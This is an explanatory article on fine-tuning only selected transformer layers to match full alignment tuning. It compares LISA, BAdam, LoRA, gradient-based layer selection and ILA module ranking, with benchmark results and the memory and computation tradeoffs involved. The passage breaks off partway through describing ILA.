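# Fine-Tuning Only Selected Layers to Reproduce Full Alignment Tuning

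## What it means to train only some layers

Alignment tuning turns a pretrained language model, which continues text plausibly, into an assistant. It adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that training can change, so that the model follows instructions, gives the kinds of answers people prefer or solves problems more reliably. Developers normally let this training change every layer, which is called full tuning. Partial tuning changes only chosen layers and keeps the others frozen at the weights they had when tuning began.

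Training only some layers saves memory, because a frozen layer needs far less of it during training. If training five layers out of thirty-two produces the same assistant as training all of them, that may also indicate where in the network alignment tuning takes effect.

### The stack of layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks each one up in an embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. That row is the token's first hidden state. The state then passes up through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it.

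A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward network (also called an MLP) then processes each position on its own. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) gives the standard notation, in which $x_i$ is the hidden state that enters layer $i$ and $c_i$ is what the layer adds:

$$c_i = \mathrm{Attn}_i(x_i) + \mathrm{MLP}_i\big(x_i + \mathrm{Attn}_i(x_i)\big), \qquad x_{i+1} = x_i + c_i$$

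After the last layer, an output matrix converts the final state into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores give the probabilities for the next token. The bottom layers are nearest the input, and the top layers are nearest the output.

Every layer adds to the same running state, so a change in one layer affects every layer above it and, for a given text, none below it. If training alters layer 10, layers 11 and up receive different input and produce different output, even if their own weights are frozen.

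LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, gives a sense of the proportions.

| Part of LLaMA-2-7B | Size of the matrices | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, in each layer | four of 4,096 × 4,096 | 67 million |
| Feed-forward network, in each layer | three of 4,096 × 11,008 | 135 million |
| One whole layer | | 202 million |
| Embedding matrix | 32,000 × 4,096 | 131 million |
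| Output matrix | 32,000 × 4,096 | 131 million |

The model has about 6.74 billion parameters, and one layer holds 3% of them. The embedding and output matrices together are larger than a layer, and some methods train them in addition to the selected layers. Training two layers updates 405 million parameters, or 6% of the model, and including both matrices raises this to 667 million, or 10%.

### The stages of alignment tuning

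Alignment tuning usually proceeds in stages, each starting from the model the previous stage produced. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), starts from the pretrained model. Developers collect example instructions with good answers and train the model to predict each answer with the ordinary next-token loss.

The next stage uses comparisons between answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the older method. The SFT model produces two answers to each prompt, and human labellers pick the better one. Developers fit a separate reward model to those choices, then use reinforcement learning (RL) to train the language model towards answers with a high reward. A penalty keeps the language model close to the SFT model, because the reward model is accurate only for answers resembling those in its training data.

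The method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), needs neither the separate reward model nor the RL. It trains on the pairs directly. The loss rests on one quantity for each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$s(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

With $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

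Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, which is the SFT model when one is available. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the reference. The fraction in $s(y)$ is the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the reference, so the loss falls when this ratio rises for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. When training starts from the reference model, $s$ is zero for both answers and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. A DPO loss of 0.68 therefore reflects only a small average shift.

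RL can also work without human preferences. For math or programming problems, software can check the final answer and supply the reward. GRPO, a common algorithm for this, samples several answers to the same problem and scores each one against the group's average. Such training sometimes skips SFT. For example, *LoRA Without Regret*, a study of resource-efficient tuning by the AI company Thinking Machines, ran RL directly on the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B.

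The starting model determines how much change in behavior the selected layers must reproduce. SFT has to turn a text predictor into a model that answers questions, while DPO usually refines a model that already does. A set of layers large enough for DPO may therefore be too small for SFT.

### What freezing saves

A training step first runs text through the network and computes the loss, which is called the forward pass. The backward pass then works from the output down, computing gradients that indicate how to change each weight to lower the loss. An optimiser then updates the weights. Freezing a layer removes the update for that layer, but only part of the backward pass.

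Thinking Machines count the multiplications needed for an $N \times N$ weight matrix. The forward pass takes $N^2$. The backward pass takes another $N^2$ to compute the gradient for the matrix's input, which the layers below need, and $N^2$ more to compute the gradient for its weights. A frozen matrix doesn't need the weight gradient, but it still needs the forward multiplication because the layers above depend on its output. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024) point out in *SmartFRZ* that a frozen layer can skip the input gradient only if every layer below it is frozen too.

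*SlimFit* (2023) works through a small case, a network of three layers with a frozen middle layer. Without the bias terms, the layers compute $y_1 = xW_1$, $y_2 = y_1W_2$ and $y_3 = y_2W_3$. The chain rule then gives the gradient for the bottom layer:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_1} = x^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial y_3}\,W_3^{\top}\,W_2^{\top}$$

The frozen matrix $W_2$ is still in the formula. The backward pass has to multiply by it to reach $W_1$, although the optimiser never changes it.

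If the frozen layers are all at the bottom, the backward pass can stop when it reaches them, because no layer below that point needs a gradient. *Backpropagation as a Nilpotent Linear System* (Boughammoura, 2026) states this rule formally for a network whose first $k$ layers are frozen. Freezing the top layers saves only the computation of their weight gradients, because the gradient starts at the output and must pass through them to reach the trainable layers.

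In *BAdam*, Luo, Yu and Li (2024) timed backward passes on Llama 3-8B. Computing gradients for every layer took 0.64 seconds. Computing them for the bottom layer alone took 0.33 seconds, about half as long, which fits the count of multiplications. Computing them for the top layer alone took 0.03 seconds.

The memory used by the weights and the optimiser depends much less on depth. For each trainable weight, the usual optimiser, Adam, keeps two running averages, and training also stores a gradient and a high-precision copy. Luo and colleagues put the total at roughly 18 bytes per trainable weight, against 2 bytes for a frozen one. They estimated that tuning all of Llama 3-8B at once with Adam would need at least 145 gigabytes, whereas training it one block at a time took them 23.5 gigabytes.

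### LoRA: small changes to large matrices

Partial tuning restricts which layers can change. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a method that instead restricts how a weight matrix can change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original matrix $W$ frozen and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$. The rank $r$ sets the size of the addition, and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. $B$ starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins. One attention matrix in LLaMA-2-7B has 16.8 million weights, and LoRA of rank 16 trains 131,072 numbers in their place, less than 1% as many.

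LoRA in every layer still counts as full tuning, because every layer can change, but researchers can also confine it to a few layers. In *Hierarchical Alignment*, Chen, Dong and Zhang (2025) add LoRA matrices only to a chosen run of neighbouring layers and train them with DPO. One of their comparisons gives both conditions the same number of trainable parameters. A fair comparison also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of the optimiser's steps. Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for LoRA is about ten times the best rate for ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights, so an experiment that uses the same rate for both may handicap one of them.

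### Three ways to test a set of layers

In the simplest design, researchers choose which layers to train before training begins and keep the rest frozen. Hu and colleagues include an early example among their baselines, a version of GPT-2 with only the top two layers trained. In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) train a single layer with RL. If the result matches full tuning, the chosen layers are sufficient for the effect, but they may not be necessary, since another set might do equally well. To show that they are necessary, researchers have to freeze them, train all the others and find that the effect doesn't appear.

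In a second group of methods, the set of trainable layers changes during training. *LISA* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) picks a few layers at random and picks again at regular intervals, while BAdam trains each block in turn for the same number of optimiser steps. Training only a small part of the network at any moment saves memory, but every layer may have changed by the end. A good score from such a method is therefore evidence that the layers don't all need to change at the same time, but much weaker evidence that training a few layers is enough.

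Researchers can also train all the layers, then return some to their starting weights or delete their LoRA matrices, and measure how much worse the model performs. Chen and colleagues found that removing the trained adapters from an eleven-layer window around the middle of Llama-3.1-8B lowered the quality of its answers. A drop like this shows that the finished model depends on those changes, but not that training would have failed without them. Layers adjust to one another during training, so the other layers might have compensated if the researchers had frozen that window from the start.

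### Benchmarks and the recovered share

Five benchmarks recur in studies of partial tuning:

- MT-Bench has 80 questions with follow-ups, and a judge model grades the answers from 1 to 10.
- AlpacaEval 2 reports how often a judge model prefers the answers to those of a reference model, with a correction for length.
- Arena-Hard makes a similar comparison on 500 difficult prompts from real users.
- IFEval gives instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required format.
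- GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems in words. It tests arithmetic reasoning and not instruction following.

A high GSM8K score after partial tuning is thus no evidence that the model has learned to behave as an assistant.

To compare results across models, researchers can express the gain from partial tuning as a fraction of the gain from full tuning on the same benchmark:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{partial score} - \text{starting score}}{\text{full-tuning score} - \text{starting score}}$$

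A share of 0 means partial tuning gained nothing, and a share of 1 means it gained as much as full tuning. The share can exceed 1. Zhang and colleagues call this ratio "layer contribution" when only one layer is trained.

The recovered share becomes unstable when full tuning gains little. Suppose a model scores 40 before tuning, 60 after full tuning and 55 after partial tuning. The recovered share is 15/20, or 0.75, and a one-point error in the partial score changes it only to 0.70 or 0.80. Now suppose the model scores 42 after full tuning and 41.5 after partial tuning. The share is still 0.75, but a one-point error changes it to 0.25 or 1.25. If full tuning gains nothing, the denominator is zero and the share is undefined.

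This happens with real scores too. In one of Luo and colleagues' experiments, full tuning raised Llama 3-8B's GSM8K score from 25.9 to 54.5, while BAdam raised it to 48.1, recovering 0.78 of full tuning's gain of nearly 29 points. Their MT-Bench results for Llama 2-7B, which started at 3.93, are far less steady. After one pass through the data at the higher of two learning rates, full tuning scored 4.41 and BAdam 4.79, a share of 1.79. After two more passes, they scored 5.16 and 4.87, a share of 0.76. In another run, full tuning overfitted and left Llama 3-8B below its starting score on MT-Bench, so any partial method that improved the model would have a negative share. Reports of a recovered share should therefore include the raw scores for the starting model, full tuning and the partial method.

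Zhang and colleagues found that training a single layer could recover most of the gain from full RL training, and in some cases exceed it. Researchers disagree about what makes such results possible. Almost any layers may work, provided that training reaches each of them in turn, or the effect may depend on particular layers. If it does, another question is whether a layer's depth alone is enough to identify them.

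## The view that layers trained in turn at random suffice

If training almost any layers works, there is no need to find the right ones. LISA (Layerwise Importance Sampled AdamW) repeatedly picks a new random set of layers to train. AdamW is a common variant of Adam that also shrinks the weights a little at each step. Pan and colleagues used LISA for instruction tuning and reported higher scores than with full tuning.

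### The observation behind LISA

The idea came from a comparison of LoRA with ordinary full tuning. Pan and colleagues trained GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B both ways on Alpaca-GPT4, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers written by GPT-4. After every step they recorded the size of each layer's weights, and they averaged it over the run:

$$w^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|\theta_t^{(\ell)}\big\|_2$$

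Here $\theta_t^{(\ell)}$ is the weights of layer $\ell$ after step $t$, and $T$ is the number of steps. The double bars denote the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The embedding and output matrices also count as layers here.

Under LoRA, the norm of the embedding matrix or the output matrix was often hundreds of times larger than the norms of the layers in between. Full tuning did not produce such a large imbalance. Pan and colleagues concluded that the two methods emphasize different parts of the network. They suggested that LoRA quickly learns to group words of similar meaning in the embedding matrix, but acknowledged that there could be other explanations. The norms measure how large the weights are, not how far training moved them, so they are only indirect evidence of which layers LoRA changes most.

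### The sampling rule

LISA imitates LoRA's emphasis without limiting the rank of the changes. Let $\tilde{w}^{(\ell)}$ be the norm of a layer under LoRA and $w^{(\ell)}$ its norm under full tuning. One could give every layer its own learning rate, scaled by the ratio of the two. Pan and colleagues instead keep a single learning rate and train each layer only part of the time, with probability

$$p^{(\ell)} = \frac{\tilde{w}^{(\ell)}}{w^{(\ell)}}$$

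On this view, training layers in random turns suffices because the average update is the same. A layer that trains one sixteenth of the time at the full learning rate should move about as far as one that trains all the time at a sixteenth of the rate. Statisticians call this importance sampling, in which items with more weight are drawn more often.

In practice, Pan and colleagues don't calculate the ratio layer by layer. They set the probability to 1 for the embedding and output matrices, and to $\gamma/N_L$ for every layer in between, where $N_L$ is the number of layers and $\gamma$ is how many of them should train at once. The procedure is then short:

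1. Freeze everything except the embedding and output matrices.
2. Pick $\gamma$ layers at random and unfreeze them.
3. Run AdamW for $K$ steps.
4. Go back to the first step, and repeat until the run ends.

Picking exactly $\gamma$ layers, rather than deciding separately for each one, caps memory use. With $\gamma = 2$, tuning LLaMA-2-7B took 23 gigabytes in the paper's tests, compared with 59 for full tuning.

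Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) observe in *MISA* that LISA treats only the two matrices as especially important and gives all the transformer layers the same chance of being trained, although the method's name suggests that it samples layers by importance. Pan and colleagues list this uniform choice among their limitations and expect a better-informed one to work better. It is an advantage for studying which layers matter, however, because it makes LISA a test of layers picked without regard to their importance.

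### Results on instruction tuning

Pan and colleagues trained three models for one pass through Alpaca-GPT4 and scored them on MT-Bench. They compared LISA, which trained two layers at a time, with rank-128 LoRA on every layer and with GaLore, which updates all the weights but saves memory by compressing the gradients.

| Model | Start | LoRA | GaLore | Full tuning | LISA | LISA's recovered share |
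|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama (22 layers) | 1.25 | 1.90 | 2.61 | 2.21 | 2.57 | 1.38 |
| Mistral-7B (32 layers) | 4.32 | 4.41 | 4.36 | 4.64 | 4.85 | 1.66 |
| LLaMA-2-7B (32 layers) | 3.29 | 4.45 | 4.63 | 4.75 | 4.94 | 1.13 |

LISA beat full tuning on all three models and on a 70-billion-parameter one. Mistral-7B's share is the highest in the table but the least reliable, because full tuning raised that model's score by only 0.32 points. The comparison is most reliable for LLaMA-2-7B, which gained 1.46 points from full tuning. Pan and colleagues chose each method's learning rate by search, and LISA's was ten times that of full tuning.

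Repeating LISA with different random choices of layers changed each model's score by at most 0.05. LLaMA-2-7B scored 4.94, 4.92 and 4.89; Mistral-7B scored 4.85, 4.82 and 4.82; and TinyLlama scored 2.57, 2.55 and 2.60. By comparison, LISA's lead over full tuning on LLaMA-2-7B was 0.19. Only one full-tuning score is reported for each of these models, so it is unknown how much those scores would vary between runs.

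Pan and colleagues attribute LISA's lead to regularisation. Restricting what can change at any one time may keep the model from fitting its training examples too closely, much as dropout does by switching off random parts of a network during training. If so, LISA leads partly because full tuning did some damage, and a share above 1 doesn't mean that two layers can learn more than thirty-two.

The knowledge tests can't show whether LISA recovers the gains from full tuning. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, LLaMA-2-7B scored 45.87 before tuning, 45.66 after full tuning and 46.21 after LISA, so full tuning produced no gain for LISA to recover.

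### More layers at once, and how often to switch

Pan and colleagues also tried four values of $K$ for each value of $\gamma$, using a lower learning rate than in the main runs.

| Model | Layers at a time | Best score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | 2 | 2.73 | 2.26 |
| TinyLlama | 8 | 2.81 | 2.53 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 2 | 4.91 | 4.64 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 8 | 5.11 | 4.73 |

Training eight layers at a time instead of two raised the score at every value of $K$, by 0.08 to 0.20 points on LLaMA-2-7B. The choice of $K$ made a bigger difference, with 0.27 points between the best and worst values for two layers and 0.38 for eight. Switching layers more often raised the score up to a point, then lowered it.

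LISA needed more layers for a heavier task. Pan and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, then tuned it on GSM8K's training problems. LISA was about as accurate as full tuning when it trained eight layers at a time, and more accurate when it trained sixteen.

### What happens when the two layers stay fixed

In one control experiment, Pan and colleagues tested more directly whether a few layers are enough. They picked two layers of LLaMA-2-7B at random, as usual, but kept training the same two instead of drawing new ones, so the other thirty kept their starting weights. Three such runs, with the same data and settings as before, scored 4.62, 4.60 and 4.67 on MT-Bench.

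The starting score was 3.29 and full tuning reached 4.75, so the recovered shares are

$$\frac{4.62-3.29}{4.75-3.29} = 0.91, \qquad \frac{4.60-3.29}{4.75-3.29} = 0.90, \qquad \frac{4.67-3.29}{4.75-3.29} = 0.95$$

Training two randomly chosen layers, together with the embedding and output matrices, thus recovered 90 to 95 percent of the gain from full tuning. All three runs also beat LoRA applied to every layer, which scored 4.45. These runs are better evidence than LISA's headline score about how many layers have to change, because they left most of the network unchanged.

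Redrawing the layers still helped. The fixed runs averaged 4.63 and the three LISA runs averaged 4.92, and every LISA run scored higher than every fixed run. But the fixed runs achieved about four-fifths of LISA's gain over the starting model.

The benefit of redrawing the layers hardly showed in the training loss. Pan and colleagues plotted loss curves for 122-step runs with $K$ set to 13, 25 and 122. At $K = 122$, the layers are drawn once and stay fixed for the whole run. All three curves ended close together, so the fixed layers could evidently fit the training examples about as well. The difference appeared only when a judge graded answers to new questions.

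Three random pairs can rule out some explanations and not others. Suppose that the effect depended on one particular layer. A random pair includes any given layer with probability 2/32, so all three pairs would include it only once in 4,096 attempts. That makes a single indispensable layer very unlikely, at least for this model and this benchmark. Now suppose that the effect required at least one layer from some band of eleven, a third of the network. A random pair contains none of the eleven with probability

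$$\frac{21}{32}\times\frac{20}{31} = 0.42$$

and all three pairs would contain at least one about 19 percent of the time. The experiment is therefore compatible with a broad region that matters more than the rest. Pan and colleagues don't report which layers the three draws picked, so readers can't check.

MT-Bench is also a coarse measure. Scoring one question in ten a single point higher raises the average by a tenth of a point. The gap of about 0.12 points between the fixed runs and full tuning is close to that size.

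### The two matrices that always train

LISA always trains the embedding and output matrices, and the fixed runs did too. In LLaMA-2-7B, these matrices have 262 million parameters, almost two-thirds as many as two layers. Changing the embedding matrix also alters the input to every layer, and changing the output matrix directly shifts the probability of every token.

Pan and colleagues reported memory use for training these matrices alone (21 gigabytes for LLaMA-2-7B, against 23 with two layers added), but no benchmark score. A score of about 4.6 would mean that the two random layers added almost nothing in the fixed-layer experiment. If the score stayed near the starting point of 3.29, most of the improvement in that experiment would have come from training the two layers, either alone or in combination with the matrices. Telling these last two cases apart would also require training two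 fixed layers with both matrices frozen.

Later work suggests that training the matrices isn't necessary when many layers are trained in turn. Liu and colleagues freeze them to save memory, since their size grows with the vocabulary. In their tests on LLaMA3-8B, which has a large vocabulary, LISA needed 56.3 gigabytes, while BAdam, which also freezes the matrices, needed 34.1. Their method, MISA, scored 5.13 on MT-Bench with LLaMA-2-7B, above the 4.94 that Pan and colleagues reported for LISA. But MISA selects what to train from across the whole network over the course of a run, so its score doesn't show how well training two fixed layers would work without the matrices.

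### How many layers a run reaches

LISA trains few layers at a time, but the number that change by the end is much larger. With 32 layers and $\gamma = 2$, a given layer misses any one draw with probability 30/32. The probability that it misses ten draws in a row is $(30/32)^{10}$, or 0.52. The expected number of different layers that a run of ten draws reaches is therefore

$$32\left(1-\left(\frac{30}{32}\right)^{10}\right) \approx 15.2$$

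This figure varies by chance, but most runs would train between 12 and 18 layers. Pan and colleagues give ten draws for their experiments with $K = 13$. At $K = 10$, their preferred setting for LLaMA-2-7B, a run has about twelve draws, and the expected number of layers rises to 17. With $\gamma = 8$ and ten draws, it is 30, nearly the whole network.

LISA trains about 10 percent of LLaMA-2-7B's parameters at any moment, but the fifteen layers and two matrices it trains over a run make up about half the model. The fixed runs changed only 10 percent. Both versions train two layers at each of the 122 steps, so the amount of training is the same. The fixed version trains the same two layers throughout, while LISA typically trains a selected layer for ten or twenty steps.

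LISA's score shows that instruction tuning works when about half the layers never train and the rest train only briefly. The evidence that a handful of layers is enough comes instead from the control runs with fixed layers, which fell slightly short of full tuning.

### BAdam: every layer in turn

BAdam, which appeared within weeks of LISA in 2024, cycles through all the layers instead of leaving coverage to chance. Luo and colleagues treat each of the 32 layers as a block and put the blocks in random order. They train one block for 100 steps, discard the optimiser's running averages for it and move on to the next. The embedding and output matrices stay frozen. With batches of 16 examples, one pass through Alpaca-GPT4 takes about 3,250 steps, just enough to train every layer once.

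BAdam's results resemble LISA's. On Llama 3-8B, which scored 5.46 on MT-Bench before tuning, BAdam averaged 6.65 over three passes and full tuning averaged 6.23, both at the lower of two learning rates. On Llama 2-7B, BAdam was ahead of full tuning on average at the higher rate but scored 4.81 to full tuning's 4.90 at the lower one.

Luo and colleagues also compared training the blocks from bottom to top, from top to bottom, and in random order. Training from top to bottom reduced the loss more slowly at first, but all three orders ended at nearly the same loss. The order therefore seems not to matter much if every layer is trained. Varying the number of steps per block from 10 to 200 made little difference on Llama 3-8B either.

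Luo and colleagues measured the rank of the change in each weight matrix as the number of independent directions needed to account for 90 percent of it. BAdam's changes had almost as high a rank as those of full tuning. Luo and colleagues present BAdam as a way to tune the whole model with less memory, and its scores support that description.

They also suggest that training in turn might beat training everything at once because each batch of examples changes only one block, which may preserve more of what the model learned in pretraining. As evidence, they report that with plain gradient descent in place of Adam, block-by-block training did much better on MT-Bench than training all the layers together, though the two reached almost the same training loss. This fits Pan and colleagues' suggestion that updating less at a time acts as regularisation.

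### What the convergence theorem covers

Pan and colleagues support LISA with a theorem as well as experiments. Let $f^{\mathrm{reg}}$ be the training loss plus a term for AdamW's shrinking of the weights, and $f^{\mathrm{reg}}_*$ its lowest possible value. Then over $T$ steps

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f^{\mathrm{reg}}(w_t) - f^{\mathrm{reg}}_* \le O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}\right)$$

The average loss approaches the best possible loss as training continues, and quadrupling the number of steps halves the bound on the gap between them.

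The theorem assumes that the loss is smooth and convex, that the gradients are bounded and that the weights stay within a bounded convex region. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below it. Training on such a function can't get stuck, because any point that no small step can improve is already the lowest. The loss of a transformer isn't convex in its weights, so the theorem doesn't apply to the models that Pan and colleagues tuned.

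The proof also doesn't match LISA in the number of updates per draw. It relies on an earlier result for an optimiser that updates random blocks, and according to Liu and colleagues that analysis allows only one update per draw, while LISA makes ten or more. Luo and colleagues' theorem for BAdam allows several updates and doesn't need convexity, but it assumes noise-free gradients computed from all the data at once.

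Liu and colleagues need none of these restrictions to prove that the gradient becomes small on average for a slightly adjusted version of MISA. A small gradient means that training has levelled off, which is weaker than reaching the lowest loss. None of these theorems concerns the quality of a model's answers. They also don't imply that a subset of the layers is enough, because they all rely on every block continuing to get its turn.

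### Sampling without replacement

LISA draws layers independently each time, so it can train the same layer twice in a row before others have trained at all. *Omni-Masked Gradient Descent* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) removes this source of unevenness with LISA-WOR, which takes each layer out of the pool once it has trained and refills the pool only when too few layers remain for another draw. In a 32-layer model with two layers per draw ($\gamma = 2$), ten draws reach 20 different layers instead of about 15, and sixteen draws reach all of them. With independent draws, it would take about 54 for the expected number of untrained layers to fall to one.

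The argument for the change is that it reduces accumulated error. Training two layers at a time means setting most of the gradient's entries to zero, so every step differs from one that uses the full gradient. If the layers are drawn independently, these errors are also independent and accumulate as noise. If every layer instead gets exactly one turn per cycle, the errors within a cycle largely cancel.

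For exact cancellation, the updates over a cycle have to give every weight the same total emphasis. The embedding and output matrices train all the time and the layers only occasionally, so Yang and colleagues multiply the layers' gradients by $N_L/\gamma$. They illustrate this with six weights, of which the first and last always train and the other four take turns:

$$(1,4,0,0,0,1)+(1,0,4,0,0,1)+(1,0,0,4,0,1)+(1,0,0,0,4,1) = (4,4,4,4,4,4)$$

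Convergence under this scheme is provably faster, and the proof does not assume convexity. The number of steps needed to bring the gradient below a small value $\epsilon$ grows as $\epsilon^{-3}$ rather than the standard $\epsilon^{-4}$.

The proof requires training each choice of layers on every example exactly once per cycle. With 32 layers and $\gamma = 2$ there are sixteen choices, so one cycle takes sixteen passes through the data. Pan and colleagues' instruction tuning used a single pass, so the theorem does not directly apply to it. The proof is also for plain gradient descent, whereas LISA uses AdamW, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradient and so largely cancels a constant multiplier on the gradient.

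Yang and colleagues tested LISA-WOR on RoBERTa, an older language model, with the GLUE language-understanding tasks. Full tuning averaged 86.55, LISA 85.75 and LISA-WOR 86.18. Drawing layers without replacement but omitting the multiplier gave 85.90, and adding the multiplier to ordinary LISA lowered the score to 85.39. So fuller coverage helped a little, and helped more with the multiplier. LISA-WOR also reached a lower loss than LISA in pretraining a small GPT-2. Yang and colleagues didn't test it on instruction tuning, where the gap between fixed and redrawn layers suggests that coverage might matter too.

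### How LISA fares on other tasks

Several groups have since used LISA as a baseline. In *GRASS*, Tian, Tang and colleagues (2026) tuned three models on arithmetic problems and on commonsense questions. Liu and colleagues ran a similar commonsense test on two newer models. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Study | Task | Model | Full tuning | LISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Arithmetic | TinyLlama | 33.48 | 33.63 |
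| | | Gemma-2B | 60.16 | 56.46 |
| | | LLaMA-2-7B | 60.46 | 56.57 |
| | Commonsense | TinyLlama | 39.34 | 37.34 |
| | | Gemma-2B | 69.51 | 68.63 |
| | | LLaMA-2-7B | 77.80 | 75.05 |
| Liu and colleagues | Commonsense | LLaMA3-8B | 86.7 | 85.9 |
| | | Qwen2.5-7B | 89.3 | 87.8 |

Full tuning beat LISA in seven of the eight comparisons, by 0.8 to 3.9 points. Neither study gives the models' scores before tuning, so the share of full tuning's gain that LISA recovered is unknown, and a deficit of a few points may be a small part of that gain. Still, the results differ from those on MT-Bench, where LISA always scored higher. The tasks here have right answers, and the models trained on thousands of examples of the same kind, so changing the whole network may teach them more and do less harm.

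None of these studies repeated the MT-Bench experiment. Liu and colleagues list MT-Bench scores for LISA next to their own, but they copied the LISA scores from Pan and colleagues. Scores from different studies may not be comparable, because the results depend on the judge and the set-up. Luo and colleagues scored the untuned Llama 2-7B at 3.93, while Pan and colleagues scored it at 3.29. That difference of 0.64 points is twice the gap between LISA and its fixed-layer control.

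The lack of tests on preference tuning is a larger gap in the evidence. Pan and colleagues tested LISA on SFT and further pretraining, and Luo and colleagues left preference tuning to future work. The later comparisons didn't include DPO or RL either. So all the support for training layers in turn comes from models trained to imitate given answers.

### Random choice against informed choice

If layers were interchangeable, choosing them carefully would gain nothing over choosing at random. IST, another method from 2024, was an early attempt to choose carefully. It weakens individual layers' contributions, measures the effect and uses reinforcement learning to estimate which layers matter. In Tian and colleagues' commonsense test on LLaMA-2-7B, IST scored 75.54, slightly above the 75.05 of LISA, which chooses at random. The gain was larger when IST was added to LoRA, where Liu and colleagues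 quote an average of 84.6 on LLaMA3-8B, against 82.5 for LoRA alone.

GRASS and MISA both use gradients instead. When training updates a single block of weights by a small step, the loss falls roughly in proportion to the square of that block's gradient norm. Training should then favour blocks with large gradients, but always picking the largest would leave the others untrained. Liu and colleagues therefore maximise the expected fall in the loss minus a penalty for departing from a uniform choice, which gives block $b$ the probability

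$$p_b = \frac{\exp\big(\eta\,\|g_b\|^2\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\eta\,\|g_j\|^2\big)}$$

Here $g_b$ is the block's gradient. At $\eta = 0$ every block is equally likely to be chosen, as in LISA, and a larger $\eta$ makes blocks with large gradients more likely to be chosen. Tian and colleagues use a similar formula for whole layers, with the average gradient norm in place of its square.

On the arithmetic problems, GRASS brought LLaMA-2-7B to 59.59, three points above LISA's 56.57. Tian and colleagues also tested a version that measured the gradients only at the start and kept the resulting probabilities for the whole run. It scored 56.59 on LLaMA-2-7B, almost the same as LISA. It did worse than LISA on TinyLlama (30.69 against 33.63) and better on Gemma-2B (59.00 against 56.46). Ranking the layers only at the start of training was therefore not reliably better than not ranking them. Most of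 the benefit on LLaMA-2-7B came from updating the ranking during training, which suggests that the useful layers change during a run.

The number of layers trained at a time mattered about as much as which layers were trained. With the best sampling period, GRASS scored 59.59 with two layers at a time, 60.37 with four and 62.46 with eight, compared with 60.46 for full tuning.

Liu and colleagues made the most direct comparison, on LLaMA3-8B. They divided the layers into modules, which are individual weight matrices, and tested four ways of choosing which modules to train. The number of trainable parameters at any moment was the same for all four.

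| How the modules were chosen | Mathematics | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based probabilities (MISA) | 73.6 | 86.6 |
| Uniformly at random | 71.1 | 85.9 |
| Always the highest-ranked | 71.2 | 86.0 |
| Always the lowest-ranked | 69.6 | 82.1 |

Choosing modules at random did as well as always training the highest-ranked ones, even though the latter left many modules untrained for the entire run. Always training the lowest-ranked modules scored 1.5 points lower than random choice in mathematics and 3.8 points lower in commonsense, though its commonsense score of 82.1 was still close to LoRA's 82.5. Modules therefore differ in how much they can contribute, but a random draw seldom consists only of the weakest ones.

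## The view that each model has its own set of important layers

If some modules contribute much more than others, a small set of them may account for most of the effect of alignment tuning. If the same set matters whatever the training data, researchers could identify it once for each model and reuse it. *Understanding Layer Significance in LLM Alignment* (Shi, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with a method called ILA (Identify the Important Layers for Alignment). The researchers found that the ranking of a model's layers by importance changed little from one instruction dataset to another, and that freezing the lowest-ranked quarter improved the model's answers.

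The "layers" in the title are individual weight matrices, also called modules. LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B each have 225 of them, seven in each of 32 transformer layers plus the output matrix. Training 30 percent of them means training about 68, which could fill about ten transformer layers or be spread over all 32, so ILA's percentages can't be converted into numbers of transformer layers.

In a pilot experiment, Shi and colleagues trained different kinds of modules in LLaMA-2-7B on LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully chosen instructions and answers. Training only the feed-forward matrices gave an MT-Bench score of 3.41, close to the 3.45 from LoRA on every module. Training only the attention matrices gave 3.31. These results suggested that modules differ in importance, and they designed ILA to rank the modules one by one.

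### How ILA ranks modules

ILA works in four steps:

1. Train all the modules, normally with LoRA, until the loss is stable, meaning that it changes by less than a small amount $\epsilon$ from one step to the next.
2. Hold the trained changes fixed and multiply each module's change by its own gate, a number between 0 and 1.
3. Adjust the gates by gradient descent to make the training loss as low as possible.
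4. Rank the modules by their gate scores.

If $\theta_0^i$ is the starting weights of module $i$ and $\Delta\theta^i$ is the change that training made, the gated weights are

$$\theta_{\mathrm{mask}}^i = \theta_0^i + \sigma(s_i)\,\Delta\theta^i$$

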